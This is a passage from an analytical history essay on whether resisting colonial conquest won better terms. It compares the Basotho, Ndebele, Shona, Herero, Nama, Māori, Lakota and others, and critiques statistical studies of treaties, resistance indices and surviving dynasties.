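The three rulers got terms much like those of the Basotho without having to fight a war like the Gun War. They kept their offices and reserves of land that settlers could not buy, and their territories stayed under the imperial government until independence in 1966. But they were asking Britain to protect land that attracted fewer settlers than the Caledon valley, because much of Bechuanaland was too dry. British Bechuanaland, farther south, was a separate colony, which Britain handed to the Cape in 1895.

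These peoples had also gone to war at times. Sebele's father, Sechele, fought the Transvaal Boers in 1852, and Kgama sent men to help the company against the Ndebele in 1893. Kgama's diplomacy may have worked partly because he had been a useful military ally.

Lewanika, king of the Lozi in Barotseland, now western Zambia, made a weaker bargain. In 1890 he granted Rhodes's company mineral rights in return for protection and £2,000 a year, believing he was dealing with the Queen's government. A later agreement cut the payment to £850. Lewanika kept his throne, and Barotseland had special status within Northern Rhodesia until 1964, but the company took over much of his power.

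The Lozi may not have been able to fight for better terms. According to the UNESCO history edited by Boahen, the aristocracy feared a slave uprising if it opposed the British. A failed war might have destroyed the kingdom, so the Basotho's success is probably the wrong standard for judging Lewanika's choice. The slaves would have judged the alliance differently because it protected their masters' position at first, though in 1906 the company had Lewanika proclaim an end to slavery.

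### Māori who fought for the Crown

Some Māori peoples fought alongside the government in the New Zealand wars of the 1860s. Te Arawa, from the Bay of Plenty, blocked reinforcements heading for the Waikato in 1864. Ngāti Porou, on the East Coast, fought on the government's side later in the decade, after a civil war within the tribe. Both pursued their own interests as well as the Crown's.

Ngāti Porou and Te Arawa benefited from their military service to the government. Ngāti Porou largely escaped land confiscation, and Te Arawa received some of the land taken from other Māori. Oliver and Fage saw losing land to the colonial power's allies as one of the dangers of resistance.

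But the confiscation law of 1863 applied to whole districts. Once the government decided that a considerable part of a tribe had rebelled, it could take land anywhere in the district, including the land of people who had stayed out of the war or supported the Crown. These owners could seek compensation in a special court, but people the court judged to be rebels could not. Even so, compensation in money or other land did not necessarily restore the place a family had lost.

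Alliance with the Crown gave no lasting protection from the Native Land Court. The court was sitting in Te Arawa and Ngāti Porou districts by the 1870s, while King Country Māori kept it out until 1886. By that measure, some of the government's former enemies did better than its allies. But the Waikato tribes, who had fought in the same war as the King Country Māori, lost most of their land at once. The results of fighting varied much more than those of alliance, and a cautious leader might have thought that reason enough to side with the Crown.

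### Changing sides

It is often hard to tell which peoples fought the colonial powers and which allied with them. Van Walraven and Abbink (2003) note in *Rethinking resistance in African history* that even the labels are loaded, because they recalled Nazi-occupied Europe, where collaboration meant treason.

Shona religious leaders in the Mazoe valley of Southern Rhodesia changed their strategy quickly. According to Boahen, the most influential spirit mediums first told people to listen carefully to missionaries, then urged them to join the risings of the 1890s and drive out the whites. After the defeat, the mediums advised parents to send their children to mission schools to learn what they could. Classifying these people by what they did in 1896 would leave out most of their dealings with the Europeans.

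People in the same society could also want different things, so the same event could involve resistance by some and alliance by others. According to van Walraven and Abbink, some historians argued from the 1970s that class interests determined who resisted. Slave traders might fight to protect their business while the slaves ran away to the Europeans. In East Africa, settlements of slaves who had escaped from coastal plantations supported a British company in opening a new trade route inland.

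### How a neighbour's war changes the comparison

Even when one people clearly fought the conqueror and another clearly helped, their outcomes were not independent. Robinson's theory implies that a conqueror will concede more for help when it needs that help more, so a people that still resists enables its cooperative neighbours to demand more. Kgama's men were more valuable to the company because the Ndebele were dangerous, just as cooperative chiefs were more valuable to the Dutch while other Acehnese fought on.

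Suppose that two peoples would each keep land worth 10 if neither resisted. One decides to fight. The war would cost the conqueror 30 without help but only 18 with the other people's help, so the conqueror would pay up to 12 for the alliance. Suppose the fighters win terms worth 15 and the ally bargains for a payment of 8. The ally, which also keeps its land, ends up with 18.

| | Neither resists | One fights and the other helps the conqueror |
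|---|---|---|
| People that fights | 10 | 15 |
| People that helps | 10 | 18 |

Resistance improved the terms of both peoples, although the fighters ended the war with 3 less than the allies. A historian who compared the two only after the war might conclude from that gap that resistance had failed. Some of the gap came from the alliance, which made the fighters' war harder to win, rather than from their decision to fight.

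Resistance can also harm neighbouring peoples who did not resist. In New Zealand, loyal Māori could lose their land because a neighbour rebelled. On the Plains, some of the hunting territory that the Lakota won in 1868 had been the land of the Crow, who were friendly to the United States. Using the Crow to estimate how the Lakota would have fared without fighting therefore makes Lakota resistance look more beneficial than it was.

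These comparisons can still help show whether one people would have done better by changing sides while its neighbours carried on as before. For the Crow, joining the Lakota in 1876 would probably have been a mistake. But the terms that the Crow, Kgama or Te Arawa received do not show what a conqueror would have offered if nobody had resisted. That would require comparing whole regions where people fought with regions where hardly anyone did, which were rare in Africa.

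## What do statistical studies of resistance and its price show?

The statistical studies closest to this question each cover only part of it. Studies of the United States compare the terms that Native nations received, but mostly over time rather than between nations that fought and those that did not. The main study of Africa measures resistance but compares it with incomes in 2000, not with the terms of surrender.

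### Harsher terms from the 1820s

Spirling (2012), in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians*, analysed almost 600 agreements that Native nations signed with the United States between 1784 and 1911 to find out whether the terms became harsher after 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to negotiate treaties with tribes. From then on the House of Representatives had more say, and its members answered to voters who might want the land.

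Spirling used a computer to score how similar the agreements were in wording, and placed those with more wording in common closer together. A single line was enough to describe the main differences. From the words in the agreements and some well-known examples, Spirling concluded that the line ran from milder to harsher demands for land and resources. Spirling then looked at when the average agreement became harsher or milder.

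The change in 1871 made little difference. In a short summary of the article, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling puts the turning point about fifty years earlier. In the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and many tribes weaker, it began to drive much harder bargains. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains similarly dates the shift in numbers in favour of European Americans to after 1812.

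In Anderson and McChesney's counts, battles began to outnumber treaties only later, at some point between 1830 and the 1840s. Terms therefore worsened while battles were still fairly rare, so more frequent fighting is unlikely to have been the main reason. That fits Fearon's model, in which a conqueror concedes less as its chance of winning rises. We can't tell from this timing whether a nation that fought in, say, 1825 got better terms than a neighbour that did not.

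Comparing the wording of treaties is also an imperfect way to compare their terms. Catalano (2018), in *Digitally Analyzing the Uneven Ground*, found that treaty drafters often copied content and language from earlier treaties. Such a comparison could rate the Lakota treaty of 1868 as similar to that year's treaty with the Shoshone and Bannock, which shared many of its provisions, even though only the Lakota had won the closure of a road and its forts.

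Treaty promises might also go unfulfilled. Congress never ratified 18 treaties made with nations in California in the 1850s. Peoples whom settlers destroyed or drove away without a treaty are missing from the data, so the worst outcomes are underrepresented.

### Land prices and the threat of force

In *The elasticity of force*, a 1992 thesis at Montana State University, Wood examined the price of land and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to reduce what it paid. This supports the argument, which Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo later modeled, that force mattered even when the government bought land. Nations able to make war expensive may have got higher prices as a result, but higher prices could also be explained by their owning better land or having dealt with the government earlier, when it was weaker.

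Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, combine data by decade on land cessions, treaties, reservations and population density. They find that even light settlement of neighbouring areas sped up the transfer of Native land. They explain this through each side's threat point, or what it could expect if talks failed. As the United States' threat point improved, Native nations found it harder to keep control of their land.

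Much of that improvement came from political pressure and court rulings rather than the army. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson thought it fairer and cheaper to send soldiers against settlers who intruded on Indian land than to fight an Indian war for them. Over the next few decades squatters pressed Congress, and the courts weakened Native title. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), for example, the Supreme Court recognised Georgia's right to sell a future claim to land that its Native owners had not ceded. A Native nation could therefore lose bargaining power without losing a battle, and fighting well might not have restored it.

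Some communities also did well by peacefully refusing to move. In 1838 officials were encouraging Native communities in Michigan to go west, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought with government payments for earlier cessions. Carlos and colleagues think these communities succeeded where others failed probably because settlers wanted Michigan's land less than Georgia's. A study that recorded only who refused and who stayed would therefore overstate the effect of refusing.

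### An index of African resistance

*The White Man's Burden* (Kodila-Tedika, Asongu and Cinyabuguma, 2024) examines whether African countries that resisted conquest more were poorer a century later. It scores resistance in 42 sub-Saharan countries from 1 to 5.

| Score | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under full European control before 1885 | Lesotho, Mauritius |
| 2 | Brought under control by treaty in 1885–1914, without notable fighting | Botswana, Zambia |
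| 3 | Conquered by force in 1885–1914, with effects on the population | Ghana, Zimbabwe |
| 4 | Conquered by force in 1885–1914, against resistance movements | Namibia, Tanzania |
| 5 | Not fully controlled before 1914, because of revolts or guerrilla war | Angola, Ethiopia, Liberia |

They then use regression to estimate how income varies with the resistance score among countries that are alike on other measures, including slave exports before 1900, the strength of central government before colonial rule, and which European power ruled the country. Income is on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient of −0.302 means that each extra point of resistance is associated with about 26 per cent lower income per person.

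| Method | Countries | Coefficient | Difference in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance score alone | 42 | −0.302 | 26% lower per point |
| With slave exports | 42 | −0.217 | 20% lower per point |
| With all the controls | 40 | −0.191 | 17% lower per point |
| With all the controls, outliers removed | 32 | −0.257 | 23% lower per point |
| Instruments | 40 | −0.325 | 28% lower per point |
| Matching | 28 | −0.461 | 37% lower in one group than the other |

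These differences are very large. Going by the first and third rows, a country scoring 5 would have 30 to 47 per cent of the income of a country scoring 1. The estimates are also imprecise. With all the controls, the data are compatible with anything from a third less income per point to slightly more income.

Countries that resisted more may have been poorer for other reasons, so Kodila-Tedika and colleagues also use instruments. An instrument is a variable that affects resistance and can affect income only through it. If it predicts income, resistance is probably the cause. Their instruments include latitude, rugged terrain, the influence of Islam before colonial rule and distance from the old slave-trading routes.

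These probably also affect income in ways other than through resistance and the slave trade. Latitude, for example, influences farming and disease. The index comes from a study of colonial schooling, *The origins of formal education in sub-Saharan Africa* (Frankema 2012), which also found that primary school enrolment in 1960 was 15 to 17 percentage points lower in the main Islamic areas than elsewhere, even after allowing for how long each country had been under settled colonial rule. Islam, another of the instruments, could therefore have affected incomes through schooling. The instruments passed a standard statistical test, but that test checks whether they agree with one another and could miss a flaw they share.

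Matching compares countries that are similar on other measures but differ in resistance. Kodila-Tedika and colleagues describe the treated group as the countries with less resistance, but this description does not fit their result. They report that treatment lowered income, which would mean that resistance made countries richer. They presumably mixed up the two groups in the description, but the inconsistency is a reason not to rely on this estimate.

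### How might resistance have made countries poorer?

Kodila-Tedika and colleagues suggest several ways resistance could have done lasting harm. Colonies with higher resistance scores raised less public revenue per person in 1911, which left less to spend on roads, schools and health care. To show how resistance could reduce revenue, they cite Sierra Leone, where chiefs refused to pay a new tax on houses in 1898 and rebelled. Countries that resisted may also have had more violent struggles for independence, which other researchers have linked to worse institutions. This last explanation rests mostly on analogy, since those struggles came half a century or more after the conquest.

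The evidence on schools is more direct. Frankema measured resistance by the number of years a country had been under "pacified rule" before 1938. Each additional year was associated with primary enrolment 0.21 to 0.29 percentage points higher in 1938, so twenty more years would correspond to four to six more children in every hundred at school. Missionaries and their African converts ran most of the schools, and they found it easier to expand where people did not oppose them. Frankema advises caution because there are only 42 cases.

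The number of years of settled rule also reflects how long missionaries had to build schools, whether or not anyone had resisted. In 1950, Basutoland had the highest primary enrolment in British Africa, at 59 per cent. Its people had fought the Gun War, but Britain had annexed the territory early.

### What does the index measure?

The main problem is that the score can miss resistance. Lesotho gets the lowest possible score, despite the Basotho's wars with the Orange Free State and the Cape Colony, because it came under European control before 1885. Mauritius gets the same score, although it had no inhabitants to resist when Europeans first arrived. It has also been one of Africa's great economic successes since independence, so it strengthens the link between low resistance and high income even though it provides no evidence about resistance.

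At the other end of the scale, Ethiopia and Liberia score 5, although neither was a European colony by 1914 and Ethiopia had beaten an Italian army in 1896. A country that kept its independence has no surrender terms to study, and its later poverty isn't evidence of what defeated peoples gained by fighting.

A high score can also mean that a colonial power made little effort to suppress resistance. Kodila-Tedika and colleagues themselves attribute insecurity to the colonial powers' failure to invest in suppressing resistance. Europeans had less reason to spend money on controlling remote, poor places. Niger and Chad, which are landlocked and largely desert, both score 5. Their poverty may have helped cause their high scores, whereas Kodila-Tedika and colleagues assume the reverse.

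The middle of the scale combines African resistance with European violence. A score of 3 depends on whether force affected the population, so part of any harm to later incomes could come from the conqueror's violence. That harm would still matter to a people deciding whether to fight, if fighting provoked the violence. But the index cannot distinguish a massacre that followed a long war from one that followed almost no resistance.

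A single score for a whole country also hides the differences between its peoples, which matter most here. Zimbabwe's score of 3 covers both the Ndebele and the Shona, although Rhodes negotiated only with the Ndebele.

Incomes in 2000 depend on much that happened after colonial rule. Botswana and Equatorial Guinea both score 2 and grew richer from diamonds and oil that nobody had found when Europeans took over. The statistical controls do not include mineral wealth, though removing outliers may have partly corrected for this.

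National income does not measure the terms a people got, however well resistance is measured. The Basotho got comparatively good terms but did not stay prosperous, while another people might have lost its land and rulers inside a country that later became rich. The study gives some reason to think that places where European control came late and violently were poorer in 2000, but very little reason to think that a people got worse terms because it fought.

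### Which ruling families survived?

Müller-Crepon's *Continuity or Change?* (2020) measures an outcome much closer to the terms of surrender. He used an encyclopedia of African rulers to trace whether each precolonial state under Britain or France kept its own line of rulers until the colony became independent. About seven in ten of the lines under French rule ended before independence, twice the share under British rule.

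In the first year of colonial rule, the French removed almost half of all rulers and the British about 35 per cent, compared with roughly 10 per cent who lost power in an ordinary year before conquest. To check whether Britain had taken the states that were easier to rule through their own kings, Müller-Crepon also compared states on either side of British-French borders near the West African coast, where the rush inland had largely determined which power took which territory. The gap remained, although there were few states to compare and the estimates were less precise.

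His list includes several peoples whose histories are well known.

| State | How it came under colonial rule | Line of rulers lasted until |
|---|---|---|
| Basutoland | British annexation during a war with the Boers; later fought the Cape | Independence, 1966 |
| Ngwato kingdom, Bechuanaland | Accepted British protection | Independence, 1966 |
| Barotseland | Agreement with Rhodes's company | Independence, 1964 |
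| Sokoto, Northern Nigeria | Brief war with Britain | Independence, 1960 |
| Ndebele kingdom | Conquest by Rhodes's company | 1894 |
| Samori Touré's empire, West Africa | Long war with France | 1898 |

The Basotho and the Ngwato got the same result in very different ways, so fighting was neither necessary for a dynasty's survival nor always fatal to it. Six states are too few to show the average effect of fighting. The full list of more than a hundred states might show it if someone added how long each had fought. Müller-Crepon's controls cover the population, geography, farming and age of each state, but not the length or severity of its resistance. If the French met more resistance than the British, fighting could explain some of the gap between the two empires.

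The data also need checking against histories of each place. They show Madagascar's line of rulers lasting until 1960, although the French exiled its queen in 1897. Measuring only whether a royal family survived also leaves out any terms given to other people. The Ndebele line ended in 1894, for example, but Rhodes later gave posts to some of the rebel chiefs. Aceh lost its sultan, so by this measure it would count as a complete loss, even though many of its chiefs stayed in office.

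A surviving king might also have little power. For eight British colonies, Müller-Crepon collected measures of local rulers' power, such as the budgets of their treasuries and the number of British officials supervising them. Britain sent fewer officials and left local rulers more power where a centralised state had existed before conquest. This supports Gerring and colleagues' argument that empires were more likely to rule indirectly where state-like authority already existed. In a summary for the African Economic History Network, Müller-Crepon says such statistics complement detailed histories, which are more precise but less systematic.

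*The Indigenous Origins of Colonial Education* (Zaw 2023), a draft paper on British Burma, combines a local measure of resistance with an outcome that people at the time would have cared about. Zaw followed 33 districts from 1901 to 1920, when the government was moving away from its traditional reliance on Buddhist monastery schools. The government replaced local schools with ones under tighter state control only where resistance was strong and local education was already widespread. In those districts, people seem to have lost control of their schools because of resistance. Equally strong resistance did not have this effect where there was less local schooling, so an average across Burma could be misleading.

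### The data a good test would need

A good test would start from a list of peoples who faced conquest, not a list of treaties or modern countries, so that it included those who submitted, those crushed in a few months, and those who left nobody to sign an agreement. For each people, it would record how long and how intensely they fought, and count the conqueror's violence separately.

Researchers would also need to know each people's population, weapons, terrain and form of government before the war. They would have to know how much settlers wanted the land, whether the conqueror had strategic reasons to clear it, and who paid for the soldiers.

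The outcomes should include the share of land and population that survived, who appointed rulers and judges, and where the taxes went. Measuring them after five, twenty-five and fifty years would separate lasting gains from promises the conqueror soon broke. Some of this information already exists. Historians have digitised 1899 maps of American land cessions, and Müller-Crepon's treasury records show how much money some African rulers controlled.

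Even with all this, it would be hard to prove that fighting caused the terms. The best evidence would come from something accidental that lengthened some wars but not others, such as a crisis elsewhere that delayed an expedition. But such a crisis could also affect the terms directly, by making the conqueror more willing to settle. Because one people's war could affect its neighbours' terms, researchers would also have to compare whole regions, which would leave far fewer cases.

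What each conqueror offered before the fighting would probably be the hardest information to collect. Some made no offer, and others, like Rhodes's agents, never wrote down what they had promised.

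## When did resistance bring reprisals instead of negotiation?

Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company negotiated with the Ndebele in 1896 but crushed the Shona, who rebelled in the same colony three months after the Ndebele did.

The Ndebele and the Shona both had good reason to rebel. The company had invaded the Ndebele kingdom in 1893, and settlers then marked out more than 1,000 large farms around its capital, Bulawayo. *Cecil Rhodes*, a memorandum by Oriel College, Oxford, where Rhodes studied, cites a missionary's estimate that the Ndebele lost 200,000 of their 280,000 cattle. In Mashonaland, where the Shona lived, the company's chief native commissioner collected taxes by flogging people and burning villages.

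### Rhodes and the Ndebele

After the Ndebele rose in March, company and British troops shot fighters as they fled, burned villages and took or destroyed the grain. By July many of the remaining fighters were in the Matopos, a large area of rocky hills near Bulawayo. A battle north of Bulawayo that month had killed about 18 men on the colonial side. Vere Stent, a journalist travelling with Rhodes, thought these losses first made Rhodes consider peace. The commanders expected a siege of the Matopos to be expensive, and the company had to pay. One relief force eventually cost the company £250,000. The Shona had also risen in June, and Rhodes did not know how far their revolt would spread.

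The Ndebele leaders knew they could not win. According to Zim Field Guide, a local history site, the older leaders wanted peace because food was short, while the young fighters were still eager to keep fighting. General Frederick Carrington, the British commander, opposed talks before the Ndebele were beaten. Rhodes went into the hills anyway on 21 August, with three white companions.

He told the chiefs that he had disbanded the police they complained about. In October the company's administrator, Lord Grey, met 130 chiefs and offered them salaries if they would control their districts with white assistance, according to *The Matabele Rising*, a short press report in the Christchurch *Star*. But the settlement seems to have left most of the good land around Bulawayo with the settlers.

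The grain Rhodes supplied was also less generous than it sounds. Boahen puts it at 2.3 million kilograms, but Oriel College cites about 450,000 kilograms (a million pounds). The college calculates that the horses of a single British detachment had eaten about that much in seven months, mostly from African stores. The grain saved some lives in the Matopos, but little reached the outlying districts. In April 1897 an official estimated that famine had killed a quarter of the people in Inyathi, north of Bulawayo.

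The Ndebele also had no written treaty to appeal to. In 1922 a member of Parliament asked for the agreement made with them after the wars. According to Hansard, the minister replied that he knew of no such document and pointed to an account of the October meeting. Rhodes had let some Ndebele families settle on his estate in the Matopos. When he died in 1902, they feared losing this land to settlers and could cite only the promises they remembered him making.

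### Makoni's offer

The Shona chiefs fought separately, so the company could attack one stronghold at a time. It used dynamite from the mines against people sheltering in caves. In October 1896, at Chief Manyepera's caves, 60 women and children came out after the first explosion. The troops then set off several cases of dynamite, and only two of the people still inside survived.

Political division made a general peace harder to arrange, but it does not explain why the authorities refused to make peace with individual chiefs. Makoni, one of the most powerful, offered to surrender in August 1896 in return for an amnesty. Rhodes and officials of the company, which was paying for the troops, were inclined to accept, but the imperial authorities insisted on unconditional surrender. A British officer, Major Watts, dynamited Makoni's caves, captured him and had him shot after a hurried trial that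 Watts had no authority to hold.

Oriel College concludes that the execution, meant as a warning, convinced other chiefs that surrender would probably mean death. A few weeks later another chief was too frightened to come to talks and sent cattle and two gold coins instead. The troops destroyed his village. The authorities had made any promise of safety hard to believe, so a Shona chief who wanted to stop fighting had little reason to think he would live.

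Timing probably mattered too. The Ndebele negotiated while the company was also fighting the Shona, and peace with them left it with only the Shona war. In October Rhodes joined a raid that killed about thirty people in a Shona village. The company sent the imperial troops home at the end of the year to save money, but it kept fighting with its own forces until most of the remaining chiefs surrendered in August 1897.

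Many Ndebele chiefs received salaries, while the company killed or hanged several prominent Shona leaders. It is less clear that negotiation saved Ndebele lives. Oriel College estimates that fighting, famine and disease killed 8,000 to 9,000 people in Ndebele country in 1896 and 1897 and as many in Mashonaland, though the Mashonaland figure is little more than a guess. Much of the destruction in Ndebele country came before the talks.

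### The Herero and Nama

In German South West Africa, now Namibia, Governor Theodor Leutwein bargained with African leaders until he lost control to a general who refused to negotiate. Leutwein, who took office in 1893, had few soldiers and relied on shifting alliances, most importantly with Samuel Maharero, a leader of the cattle-keeping Herero, and Hendrik Witbooi, a leader of the Nama in the south. Treaties obliged some Nama groups to fight for Germany, and they did so against the Herero until the second half of 1904.

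These bargains did not stop settlers from cheating, raping and killing Africans, or from taking more and more Herero land. The Herero rose in January 1904 and killed 123 Germans, but their leaders ordered them to spare women, children and missionaries. Leutwein still hoped to negotiate. His terms would have disarmed the Herero and left them reserves barely large enough to live on, but he wanted them to survive as cattle breeders and labourers.

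Berlin gave command of the war to Lieutenant General Lothar von Trotha instead. When Leutwein pointed out that the colony needed Herero labour, Trotha replied that in a white settler colony the whites should do the work themselves. By August a large part of the Herero people had gathered at the Waterberg with their families and herds, apparently expecting the kind of peace offer Leutwein used to make. Trotha attacked on 11 August. Most of the Herero broke out and fled into the Omaheke, which had very little water, and German troops occupied the waterholes along its edge.

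In his proclamation of 2 October, published in English as *Lothar von Trotha’s Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)*, Trotha declared that soldiers would shoot any Herero found inside the German frontier, armed or not, and would drive women and children back or fire on them. In an addition for the troops, he told them to shoot over the heads of women and children, and said he expected them to take no more male prisoners. But the only place left to run was the desert. Two days later he wrote to the General Staff that the Herero nation must be destroyed or, failing that, driven out of the country.

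Kaiser Wilhelm II cancelled the order in December. The chief of the General Staff, Alfred von Schlieffen, had agreed with Trotha's aim but thought Trotha lacked the means to achieve it. The army then put Herero who surrendered into concentration camps and used them as forced labour.

The Nama went to war with Germany in October 1904, and the Herero's fate did not predetermine theirs. Eckl, Häussler and Akawa (2024), who edited *An Unresolved Issue*, stress that several Nama leaders fought separate campaigns and decided for themselves when to stop. In his chapter, Häussler finds that Trotha was more flexible with the Nama than with the Herero and even attempted peace talks. He suggests that Trotha may have felt freer to negotiate because he had no personal orders from the Kaiser for this campaign.

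Surrender gave the Nama little protection. Some of Witbooi's followers gave up their guns on the understanding that they could settle in their home district of Gibeon. In September 1906 the army instead sent about 1,700 people, including women and children, to a camp on Shark Island, off the southern coast. Almost 500 men began work on a quay there, but so many fell ill or died that the work had to stop. Ludwig von Estorff, an officer who had promised some of the prisoners better treatment, moved the camp to the mainland in April 1907, and the death rate fell sharply. By the army's own figures, 7,682 prisoners died across all the camps between October 1904 and March 1907, 30 to 50 per cent of those interned.

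The total death toll is much less certain. German History in Documents and Images' *Herero Tribesmen Captured during the Herero War in German Southwest Africa (1904)* gives a rough upper figure of 65,000 Herero, or 80 per cent of the people. Other estimates range from 24,000 to 100,000, but the highest exceeds the usual estimates of the prewar population, 70,000 to 80,000. About 10,000 of perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 Nama died.

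The government also took all the Herero's land. Wolfgang Werner, in Eckl and colleagues' volume, describes how officials rejected proposals to leave the survivors some land and banned them from keeping cattle without permission. The government wanted to force them to work for settlers, but many ran away into the bush, and farms were short of labour until German rule ended in 1915. Some farmers paid their workers in goats to persuade them to stay. In *Imperial Germany and the Herero of Southern Africa*, Gewald (2004) points out that the authorities never brought a German settler or soldier to justice for the atrocities.

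The length of the resistance cannot explain why the Herero met reprisals instead of negotiation. They had been at war for only seven months when Trotha attacked them at the Waterberg.

### Why did colonial armies attack civilians?

MacDonald's *Civilized Barbarism* (2023) gives the best statistical evidence on colonial violence. It compiles 193 cases of a state fighting a colonial war between 1816 and 2003. In 76 per cent of them the state attacked civilians as a strategy, compared with 31 per cent for wars between states. Armies burned villages in 72 per cent of the colonial cases and destroyed food in 45 per cent.

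MacDonald estimated how the probability of such attacks varied with the type of war, allowing for the conqueror's aims and military strength, among other things. The probability was 18 percentage points higher when the defenders mainly used guerrilla tactics, and 46 points higher when the two sides were of different races. It was 61 points higher in colonies with many settlers, and 34 points higher in those ruled indirectly, than in colonies the conqueror governed directly.

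Guerrilla tactics could bring reprisals on people hoping to win better terms by holding out. Avoiding battle is often the only way for the weaker side to make a war long and expensive, but it also gives the conqueror a reason to attack the villages that feed the fighters. Indirect rule could also lead to violence against civilians. MacDonald argues that a weak colonial state depended on local allies and was reluctant to control them, so the allies could use a war to loot their neighbours or settle scores. Indirect rule could therefore protect some chiefs while endangering other people.

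The estimate for race is the least secure. About 89 per cent of the wars crossed racial lines, so only about twenty are left for comparison, and the result weakens under some combinations of controls. Individual cases support it, however. British forces did not target Boer civilians in the Transvaal in 1880 and 1881. In the war of 1899 to 1902 they held Boers in terrible camps, but still treated them better than colonial troops treated Zulu rebels in 1906.

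MacDonald's data cannot show whether reprisals replaced negotiation, because he measures conduct during the war and not the terms that followed. The Ndebele experienced both reprisals and negotiation. His data also leave out conflicts with fewer than a thousand deaths, which excludes most peoples who reached a settlement early.

### Five conditions

The cases suggest five conditions that might make negotiation more likely: the war is expensive for the conqueror, settlers have little interest in the land, a higher authority restrains the settlers, the defenders' leaders can make their fighters keep an agreement, and the conqueror needs the local people as workers or taxpayers. Several entries in the table are debatable.

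| Case | War expensive? | Settlers wanted the land? | Higher authority restrained them? | Leaders could bind fighters? | Conqueror needed the people? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ndebele, 1896 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Negotiation after destruction of food |
| Shona, 1896–1897 | Less so | Yes | No | Only their own groups | Yes | Reprisals |
| Herero, 1904 | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Attempted extermination |
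| Nama, 1904–1908 | Yes | Yes | No | Only their own groups | Yes | Some talks, then camps |
| Basutoland, 1880–1884 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Somewhat | Negotiation |
| King Country, after 1864 | Potentially | Somewhat | No | Mostly | No | Negotiation |
| Aceh, after 1898 | Yes | No | No settlers to restrain | Only in their own districts | Yes | Terms for chiefs, massacres in the highlands |
| Dagestan, 1859 | Yes | Little | Little need | Only their own communities | Somewhat | Customary courts kept |
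| Circassia, 1860–1864 | Less after 1859 | Yes | No | No | No | Expulsion |
| Lakota, 1868 | Yes | Not much yet | Partly | Mostly | No | Treaty |
| Lakota, 1876–1877 | Less so | Yes | No | Partly | No | Land taken |

The cost of a war matters most when the people deciding whether to fight on also have to pay for it. The British South Africa Company was paying for the war when it negotiated in the Matopos, and the Cape gave up Basutoland after London refused to share the cost. Germany spent several hundred million marks in South West Africa, but the money did not come from Trotha or the settlers. The imperial officials who turned down Makoni's offer were not paying for the troops either.

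Settlers' demand for land explains what colonized peoples lost better than it explains whether colonizers negotiated with them. Rhodes negotiated peace with the Ndebele even though settlers held the best Ndebele farmland. No settlers were waiting for land in the Gayo region of northern Sumatra, but Dutch troops massacred whole villages on their expedition there.

A higher authority helped those resisting only when it wanted something different from what the settlers wanted. London did in Basutoland, but St Petersburg ordered the clearing of Circassia, and Berlin replaced Leutwein with a far more violent commander. Rhodesia and the King Country fit this pattern less well. In Rhodesia, the British high commissioner objected to summary executions and ordered an inquiry into Makoni's death, but the inquiry cleared Watts. In the King Country, the cost of fighting by themselves, rather than an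 outside authority, held the settlers back after 1870.

Wars were easier to end when leaders could make their fighters accept a peace, but this control did not protect them from a conqueror who refused to negotiate. Herero leaders, for example, could probably have enforced a peace, since their fighters had obeyed orders to spare women and children. In Basutoland, however, Masopha's refusal to obey anyone helped bring down Cape rule and so improved the terms the Basotho finally received.

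The need for labour is the weakest of the five explanations. The company needed both Ndebele and Shona workers, so this need cannot explain why it treated them differently. The United States did not need the Lakota as workers but signed a treaty with them in 1868. The most dangerous conquerors seem to have been those who wanted the land empty, as Russia did in Circassia and Trotha did in South West Africa, even though other Germans wanted the Herero's labour.

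There are too few cases to separate the effects of the five conditions, and most of the conditions came from studying these same wars. The Herero war fits them worst, because high costs, capable leaders and a need for labour should all have favoured a settlement. Leutwein would probably have offered one, on very bad terms. But by the time the Herero gathered at the Waterberg, another officer had replaced him as commander, so Leutwein's past conduct was a poor guide to what they could expect.

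## Did resistance bring gains to later generations?

The Herero and Nama lost most of their people and nearly all their land, yet Namibia's independence movement later used the history of their wars. Abbink and colleagues note that two histories of the German conquest considerably influenced the movement's propaganda.

A lost war can help later generations by leaving a document that courts can enforce, keeping a territory intact until the empire leaves, or leaving a memory that moves people to act together. In each case, though, the gain might have come without the war.

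### Ranger's link between resistance and nationalism

In 1968 Terence Ranger made the best-known case that the memory of resistance helped later generations, connecting Africa's early risings to the movements that later won independence. As Boahen summarizes it, Ranger argued that the risings drew in large numbers of ordinary people, as the nationalist parties later did, that their atmosphere and symbols survived in other mass movements in the intervening decades, and that nationalists openly took inspiration from a heroic past. In Zimbabwe, for example, the guerrillas of the 1970s called their war the second *chimurenga*, after the risings of 1896.

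Henri Brunschwig denied any clear line of descent from early revolts to later nationalism. Many of the revolts had defended a particular people or kingdom, whereas nationalists wanted to take over whole colonies. Edward Steinhart objected from the left that the supposed link let the small groups ruling the new states claim a revolutionary legitimacy they had not earned.

Allen Isaacman tried to answer both objections by studying a 1917 revolt in Mozambique's Zambezi valley. Its fighters wanted to free all the peoples of the valley from the Portuguese. The spirit medium Mbuya preached that all Africans were brothers in oppression, rather than calling for the return of her own Barue kingdom. Isaacman argued that this was a new level of political awareness, which answered Brunschwig's objection. To answer Steinhart's, he connected the revolt to FRELIMO, the radical movement that fought the Portuguese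 from 1964, rather than to a party of the educated elite. The second answer is less convincing now, because FRELIMO has governed Mozambique since 1975 and has had as much reason as any other ruling party to claim heroic ancestors.

Ranger himself accused Isaacman of assuming an "instant continuity" between the peasants of the 1910s and the guerrillas of the 1960s. He also denied that Zimbabwe's fighters were returning to the values of 1896. Abbink and colleagues doubt that the connection was more than what Ranger called a "continuity of resistance emotion". Historians had partly created the connection, since some leaders of the later struggles had read their books.

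An emotion can still help recruit fighters, but it doesn't seem to have determined when countries became independent. Botswana, whose main rulers had accepted British protection, became independent on 30 September 1966. Lesotho followed four days later.

### The border that kept Lesotho out of South Africa

Lesotho is the strongest case for a lasting gain from fighting. When Britain united its South African colonies in 1910, it left open the option of handing over Basutoland, now Lesotho, later. South African governments repeatedly asked for the territory, but Britain never agreed.

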